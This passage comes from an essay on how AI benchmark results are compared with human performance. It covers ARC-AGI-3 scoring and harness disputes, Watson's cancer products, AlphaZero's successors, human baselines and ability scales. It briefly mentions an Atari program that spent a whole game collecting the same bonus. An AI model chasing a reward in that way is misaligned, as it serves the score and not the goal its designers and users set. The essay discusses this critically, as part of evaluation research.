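The study's design partly explains the size of this contrast. The researchers picked versions that they expected people to cope with and on which most programs were already doing worse. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the programs couldn't, so some of the human improvement may be practice. Over a larger set of altered games, IMPALA's average score stayed above the professional tester's. The paper's title is therefore much too broad, but a program that fails to cross an empty road clearly hasn't learned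 what its original score suggested.

More varied training helps, though a program may need a great deal of it. Cobbe and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like. Cobbe's team trained programs on different numbers of levels, then tested them on new ones. With fewer than about 4,000 training levels, the programs did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even with 16,000.

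Most Atari games have far less variety than that. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, by contrast, trained on randomly generated maps and won on maps they had never seen. Their AI Index entry therefore contains some evidence of generalisation, but only to other maps in the same game.

### Watson in cancer care

After Watson's quiz victory in 2011, IBM set out to adapt it to advise doctors, working with the cancer centres Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and MD Anderson in Houston. MD Anderson spent about $62 million on its project, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved it without bringing the system into routine use. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from the product developed with Sloan Kettering. IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business in 2022.

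IBM had a huge supply of old *Jeopardy!* clues, each with a short correct answer. Cancer treatment has no comparable set of correct answers. Patient records are full of abbreviations and gaps, and nobody learns what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. STAT reported that doctors had trained IBM's cancer product on a small number of invented cases instead of real ones, so it largely learned their preferences. Researchers then tested it by counting how often it agreed with other doctors. It agreed in 93% of the 638 breast cancer cases in an Indian study, but that doesn't show that following its advice would help patients.

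Not all of this was the technology's fault. MD Anderson changed its records system during the project, and the auditors declined to judge whether the software worked. The cancer products also shared little with the quiz machine except the name and some of the language processing. Their failure shows that Watson's quiz win was a poor guide to how IBM would do in medicine, but it doesn't discredit the win itself.

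Watson is also a poor guide to current systems, because one language model can now attempt quiz questions, law exams and medical case reports without retraining. Even so, its score on one of these may not predict its scores on the others well.

### From AlphaGo to proofs and proteins

The strongest case against the AI Index warning is DeepMind's later work with AlphaGo's method. In December 2017 it announced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone by playing against itself, without the human games AlphaGo had started from. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Each game needed its own trained network, so the chess version couldn't play Go, but the method was the same.

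DeepMind then applied AlphaZero's method outside ordinary games. AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers as a one-player game. For one kind of arithmetic, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids in 47 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaProof, one of two systems that together reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 mathematics olympiad, treats each step in a proof as a move and a complete proof as a win. The proofs are in a formal language, so a computer can check every step.

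In these tasks, as in Go, the program chooses from a defined set of moves, a computer can check whether it has succeeded, and practice takes few resources. AlphaGo's win was good evidence of what its method could do where these conditions hold, but none of them holds in cancer care.

AlphaFold is a weaker example of game-playing ability carrying over to other work, though it is often described as the next step after AlphaGo. The version that transformed protein research in 2020 learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had already determined in laboratories. It used neither self-play nor AlphaGo's search. The company's money, staff and experience with large neural networks were the main things that carried over. That experience had great practical value, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but nobody in 2016 could have predicted AlphaFold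 from the moves AlphaGo played.

DeepMind also had strong reasons to publicise its successes, and nobody keeps a list of the problems on which the method failed. Deep Blue's famous win led to much less, because its chips and much of its knowledge were specific to chess. The amount of hand-built, game-specific knowledge in a program is probably the best clue to whether its method will work elsewhere, but the AI Index list doesn't consistently record it.

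### ARC-AGI-3: games that nobody has played before

Most programs on the AI Index list trained on the same game they were tested on. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built a benchmark of unfamiliar games instead. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, so they have to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

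The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this test and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

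The score depends on how many actions the AI needs:

**level score = (human actions / AI actions)²**

The human figure is the median number of actions among people who completed that level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even. If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 would score 25% and one that needed 100 would score 1%. Thinking time does not affect the score. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. An AI can earn only a little extra credit for beating the human figure on a level, and no game can score above 100%.

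The people who gave up don't affect the median, so the baseline describes a fairly good player, especially on the later levels. Someone who got stuck halfway through every game would score far below 100%.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. An AI that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would have scored 6.7%. So the models either failed most of the opening levels, which were deliberately easy, or needed far more actions than people did.

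Even the 0.50% depends on a revised baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In April the foundation switched to the median player, an easier baseline, and Opus moved into first place. But GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which an easier baseline can't explain, so something else must have changed as well. The differences between these scores are too small to justify ranking the models.

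A model could also score near zero despite being able to work out rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt five of the public games as closely as they could, using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% on the official test after the revision, completed every level of all five. The public games are easier than the private ones, and this test counted completed levels rather than actions. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in reading the grids and reasoning about space.

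### One model, two scores

Scores rose quickly over the next six months:

| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Official "Standard" | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Official "Provider Adapter" | 99.9% |

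The set-ups differ in their harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task, manages its memory and passes on its actions. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness understated what its model could do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarised instead of cut off. (The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, but OpenAI's title claims only a tripling, so its own starting figure was probably different.)

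Chollet replied that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. When OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize tested it in two setups and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

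The choice of harness affects Astra's score more than its reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also admits that it, like many others, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

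The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same treatment. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. They would surely have done worse too if they had forgotten everything except their notes after each move.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. The result is strong evidence that Astra needs fewer actions than a typical successful player, but not that it needs fewer than the best players. Astra was far less efficient in cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part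 of the test, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### Is that general intelligence?

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That is fair for the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, leaving little room for improvement. The benchmark is far from saturated in the Standard harness.

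ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true outside a game.

These limits also applied in March, when expectations were higher. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributes its headline claim to the foundation. It also reports Chollet saying that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The foundation's position in September is consistent with Chollet's statement but not with the headline. It is also easier to defend than the headline, since no set of puzzle games could cover every skill that a person can learn.

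OpenAI's definition of AGI is based on outperforming people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks. No puzzle score can substitute for that missing result.

ARC-AGI-3 is still much better evidence of generalisation than a win at Go, because Astra's developers couldn't train it on the private games, but they could train it on similar ones. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour numbering in its reasoning without being given it.

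An independent test of Claude Opus 5 raises the same suspicion about ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. This pattern would fit training on the genre but doesn't prove that such training took place.

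The public games can no longer settle such questions. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study that recorded people thinking aloud as they played, reports that well-designed harnesses now saturate the public games. It recommends new games that contradict players' usual assumptions and force them to recover from mistakes. Such games would be a harder test for a model that has only practised on the genre.

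## What makes a comparison between people and machines sound

The same model can get two very different scores on one test, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, and many of the older claims also depended on how somebody had set up the comparison. Five choices can decide the result:

- which people take part, and how researchers train and pay them (on the same phone calls, Microsoft's transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong and IBM's best got 5.1%)
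- whether both sides get the same items and the same information (AlphaStar received information from the whole StarCraft map, while its opponents had to move a camera)
- what counts as a right answer (about 12% of the ImageNet labels that researchers rechecked were wrong)
- how much data there is, given the luck involved (a machine no better than Kasparov would have won a match like Deep Blue's about 39% of the time)
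- who runs the test and who checks it (the mathematics olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI hired its own markers)

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that comparisons between people and machines are often "misguided (at best) and incoherent (at worst)". One reason they give is that a doctor reading an X-ray says yes or no, while a program gives a degree of confidence, so its results depend on the threshold for a yes. But researchers can ask doctors for probabilities too, as the PROVE-AI team did with melanoma. They also object that an image classifier has to choose a label even when a person would say "I don't know". Researchers can remove that difference too, and the machine sometimes looks better when they do.

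### Conditions that make machines look worse

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains how this happens using a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what somebody knows, and performance is what they do when they try to use it. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the verb. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they do know, and that poor muscle control hides it.

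Firestone, a psychologist, argues that comparisons with machines need the same care, and describes three ways to make them fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

Restricting people's answers the way a classifier's are restricted changed how researchers saw a famous failure. Some image classifiers confidently label certain patterns of stripes and swirls "crossword puzzle". A person would never call such a pattern a crossword, but a person can also say "it looks a bit like a crossword, but it isn't one", while the classifier has to pick from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns and made them choose from a few of the classifier's labels, people agreed with the classifier more often than chance. This doesn't show that people and classifiers see the patterns in the same way, but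 at least part of the strange behaviour came from having to choose from a fixed list.

In another case, researchers tested people and classifiers on small patches of photographs. People can recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapses if the patch gets slightly smaller. Classifiers got worse gradually on the same patches, and the researchers concluded that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. However, they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) chose patches by testing a classifier instead, its accuracy collapsed just as sharply. Their paper, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, uses this case to show how human bias can affect the interpretation of such results.

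A machine's supporters can excuse any failure as a performance problem. Testers can guard against this by removing the suspected handicap and testing again. Researchers once tried to teach a chimpanzee sign language because chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English. He learned some words but not the grammar, so his vocal tract didn't explain the failure.

Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial. Nine neural networks did little or no better than chance, and neither eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain the gap. Some researchers blamed the networks' lack of feedback connections, which carry information back to earlier layers. Funke and colleagues later concluded that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. So even a difference that survives a fair test may reflect how researchers trained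 particular networks more than what such networks can learn.

For many entries on the AI Index list, performance matters more than competence. A hospital that wants to screen patients needs to know how often a program is right in that hospital, and the program's ability to do better in other conditions doesn't help. The distinction between competence and performance matters when someone infers from a high score that a program understands a task, or from a low score that it does not.

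*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) describes a double standard in which researchers often treat a language model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, but don't treat its success as proof that it has one. This is sometimes reasonable, because a model can pass an exam written for people by memorising answers or exploiting shortcuts, as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out. But failures can mislead too. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very badly on ARC-AGI-3's grids, yet it could solve some of the games when they were presented as text.

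### Judging machines by an idealised human

Comparisons can also give people too much credit. Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* for judging an animal or a machine against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. He applies the idea to four common criticisms of neural networks, including that the networks need too much data and that they chase rewards instead of solving the problem.

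AlphaGo learned from more than 160,000 human games and over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner argues that such comparisons undercount human data, because people learn from far more examples than they notice. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain replays the experience during sleep, so Buckner suggests counting the ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples.

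That estimate depends heavily on the replay. At the ten to twelve images a second that Buckner gives for human vision, ten minutes is only about 6,000 to 7,200 images. The argument works much better for recognising toys than for Go, because Lee would have had to replay every game he ever played about 2,000 times to catch up with AlphaGo.

Buckner is more convincing about handwriting. People can learn to recognise and draw an unfamiliar character after seeing it once, and critics have used this to argue that neural networks are inefficient. But the adults tested had been reading and writing other characters for years. A comparison that counts a network's earlier training should count those years too.

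On rewards, Buckner describes players of the video game *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points. This looks as pointless as the Atari program that spent all of *Bank Heist* collecting the same bonus, yet nobody concludes that the players misunderstood the game. Buckner shows that people share the program's fault, but not that they are as unable to change their behavior. The players could have gone back to playing normally if a friend had asked them to, while the Atari program had learned nothing else.

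### How well researchers measure people

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and drew up a checklist for reporting them. They concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and AI.

Even a baseline from real experts can change a lot when somebody measures it again. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected published human scores, lists an original expert score of 81.2% on GPQA Diamond and a score of 69.7% from experts that OpenAI recruited. A model that scored 75% would have beaten only the second group. On ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside, researchers revised the human score from 91% to 73%.

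Sometimes nobody has checked whether people agree with a benchmark's answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested 117 people on 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks about social situations, morality, humour and similar subjects, with about ten people answering each question. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. They agreed 88% of the time on simple ethical questions, but only 45% of the time on whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would have given 50%. For example, the key labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive.

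If a test's answer key conflicts with most people's view of what counts as supportive, a model that matched the key 95% of the time would look superhuman even though it disagreed with most people. Ying and colleagues therefore separate "human-level" from "human-like". A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do, while a human-like one also makes similar mistakes and is unsure about similar things. For questions without a correct answer, only "human-like" makes much sense as a standard.

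The 69.7% figure shouldn't be applied to benchmarks in general. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics, whereas a mathematics test has correct answers whatever most people think. People also answered with sliders instead of choosing an option, which may have lowered the agreement.

Better reporting would let readers spot many of these problems. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for the reports that AI developers publish with new models. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but most of it would suit any benchmark. A developer that uses a human baseline should report:

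- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's
- how the developer got them to do their best, for example through instructions, time and pay

Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison. The developer should also report the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the number of runs and the margin of error. The report should state what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down beforehand.

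These details matter because developers change tests. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures into one with open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. The change was sensible, but a human score from the multiple-choice version no longer applies.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but they were inconsistent about many others, and a few appeared in none of the reports. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that following the standard wouldn't make a bad test good, since it covers only the reporting. A developer could follow it fully and still compare its model with only five crowd workers, but readers would be able to see how weak the comparison was.

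### Putting people and models on one scale

Burden suggests measuring abilities instead of reporting the share of right answers. A score of 80% on a set of mazes means little if most of the mazes are tiny. The size of the largest maze a program can reliably solve is much more informative, and it doesn't change when someone adds easy mazes to the test.

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have tried something similar for language models with a method they call a Rosetta Stone for benchmarks. They use models' scores on many tests to estimate both how capable each model is and how hard each test is. Methods of this kind usually assume an S-shaped relationship:

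**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))**

Here *s* controls how sharply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If *s* is 1, a model one point above the difficulty should score about 73%.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included people in its comparison by treating each group as another model. Average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in the relevant field 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, above a single expert and below a committee.

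This is much easier to understand than a list of benchmark scores, but it is based on very little data. Most groups have only two to four scores. On one mathematics benchmark, a single doctoral student represents all skilled generalists and a single olympiad gold medallist represents all top performers. The generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing among four options, mostly because of how the test's designers chose the questions.

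The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. With all 38, average people ranked above the experts. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which are easy for people but were hard for AI, so the method scored them highly. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests. The researchers got a sensible order by removing eight benchmarks on which difficulty for people and difficulty for AI didn't match. They disclosed this, but having to remove those benchmarks suggests that people and machines can't be measured on one scale, as Moravec's paradox would predict.

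ADeLe, a method from Lexin Zhou and colleagues, scores AI systems on 18 scales instead of one, for abilities such as spatial reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks for how much of each ability they require, from 0 for none to 5 for graduate level or similar. A system's score on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, provided they don't require more of any other ability. Because the ratings describe the questions, testing a new model doesn't change any existing score.

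Other researchers then used 183 questions from an international school test to place 13- and 14-year-olds on some of the scales. They estimated that in 2023 or 2024 language models overtook a pupil near the top fifth on every ability they could compare. But they assumed a hypothetical pupil who gets every question right up to a certain difficulty and every harder one wrong, and real pupils are less consistent. The collection also has no questions rated above 5, so it measures the strongest models poorly. ADeLe is still the better approach in principle, because it can show that a system is far ahead of people in one respect and behind in another.

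### Measuring people who work with AI

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that testing machines against people pushes developers towards replacing workers, and that researchers should instead measure how much better people do with AI than without it. They would measure the quality and speed of the work, and also whether the person learns anything, relies on the AI only when that is justified, and recovers easily from misunderstandings.

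Tests of people working with AI can have surprising results. Kulveit and colleagues cite a finding that an AI system that is more accurate on its own can make the team worse, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong. In another experiment, non-experts wrote better when a language model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when it wrote the drafts for them. In Andrew Bean's medical trial, language models did much better alone than people did when using them.

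The main objection to testing people is that it is slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using ordinary benchmarks for a first check, then models that imitate users, and finally real people when a system is nearly ready for release. The imitation users are the weak point because they probably don't get tired or confused the way real people do.

This would be a better guide for most employers and hospitals than a contest between a person and a machine. But it can't replace the contest when the claim is that a machine can do the job alone.

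### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of AI usually reply to this criticism that whenever a machine does something that used to require intelligence, critics decide that it never did. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this pattern, known as the AI effect, an "odd paradox", and a popular version is that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". People once saw chess as a test of intelligence, but after Deep Blue won, many dismissed it as mere calculation.

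Buckner thinks some critics do this with words such as "real" and "genuine". He cites critics who say a system has really learned something only if it can formally justify it, as a student might in a mathematical proof. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk. Once a machine meets one definition, a critic can always choose a stricter one.

People sometimes change a test because they have learned something. Before anyone built a strong chess program, it was reasonable to think that it would need something like general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so it was right to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. The only unfair response would be to deny that Deep Blue played chess very well.

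When critics of a claimed milestone call for a new test, their objection is more likely to be fair, rather than an excuse, if people would pass the test and a machine could too. The harder test that critics of Microsoft's 2018 translation claim asked for does well on both counts. Human translators could meet the critics' demands, and when the yearly translation contest adopted many of them, machines still came out ahead in most language pairs.

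Supporters can also choose a standard that is too easy to meet, as DeepMind did with its cut-off for Atari and Microsoft did with its definition of parity. Supporters and critics would have less to argue about if researchers agreed before the test on which people to compare the machine with, the conditions and the margin.

### A verdict on each AI Index entry

The ratings in the table apply to what a reader would take each entry to claim about the task and the people it names. An entry rated "sound as stated" may still contain small factual mistakes, which appear in the last column.

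| Entry | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | Sound as stated | Logistello beat the world champion 6–0, but in 1997, not 1980 |
| Checkers | Premature but since borne out | Chinook didn't beat the official champion in 1995; the 2007 proof showed that perfect play can't lose |
| Chess | Premature but since borne out | Six games couldn't show that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov; programs were clearly ahead by 2006 |
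| *Jeopardy!* | Sound only in narrower form | Watson was better at the quiz show, buzzer included, but not necessarily at answering questions |
| 49 Atari games | Sound only in narrower form | DQN reached 75% of one tester's score in 29 games |
| ImageNet | Sound only in narrower form | Programs beat one practised annotator, with five guesses and the official labels |
| Go | Sound as stated | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, and won 60 online games in a row |
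| Skin cancer | Sound only in narrower form | The dermatologists saw only pictures |
| Speech on Switchboard | Sound as stated | The entry claims only that Microsoft and IBM were close to parity |
| Poker | Sound as stated | Luck can't explain either win; the entry miscounts DeepStack's opponents |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Sound as stated | The score was over three times the human record, though the program was built for this one game |
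| Chinese–English translation | Premature but since borne out | The 2018 test favoured the machine; later systems outranked a human translation, though a weak one |
| Capture the Flag | Sound as stated | The agents still beat strong players after researchers slowed their reactions and worsened their aim |
| Dota 2 | Sound as stated | The entry claims only wins over amateurs, and was out of date by 2019 |
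| Prostate cancer | Sound only in narrower form | The program agreed with a specialist more often than general pathologists did, on single slides |
| Protein structure | Sound as stated | AlphaFold beat earlier methods; the entry makes no comparison with people |
| StarCraft II | Still disputed | AlphaStar had unfair advantages in its wins over professionals; its later Grandmaster rank doesn't show that it could beat the best players on equal terms |
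| Diabetic retinopathy | Sound only in narrower form | The program found more disease than Thailand's regular graders, none of whom was a retinal specialist |
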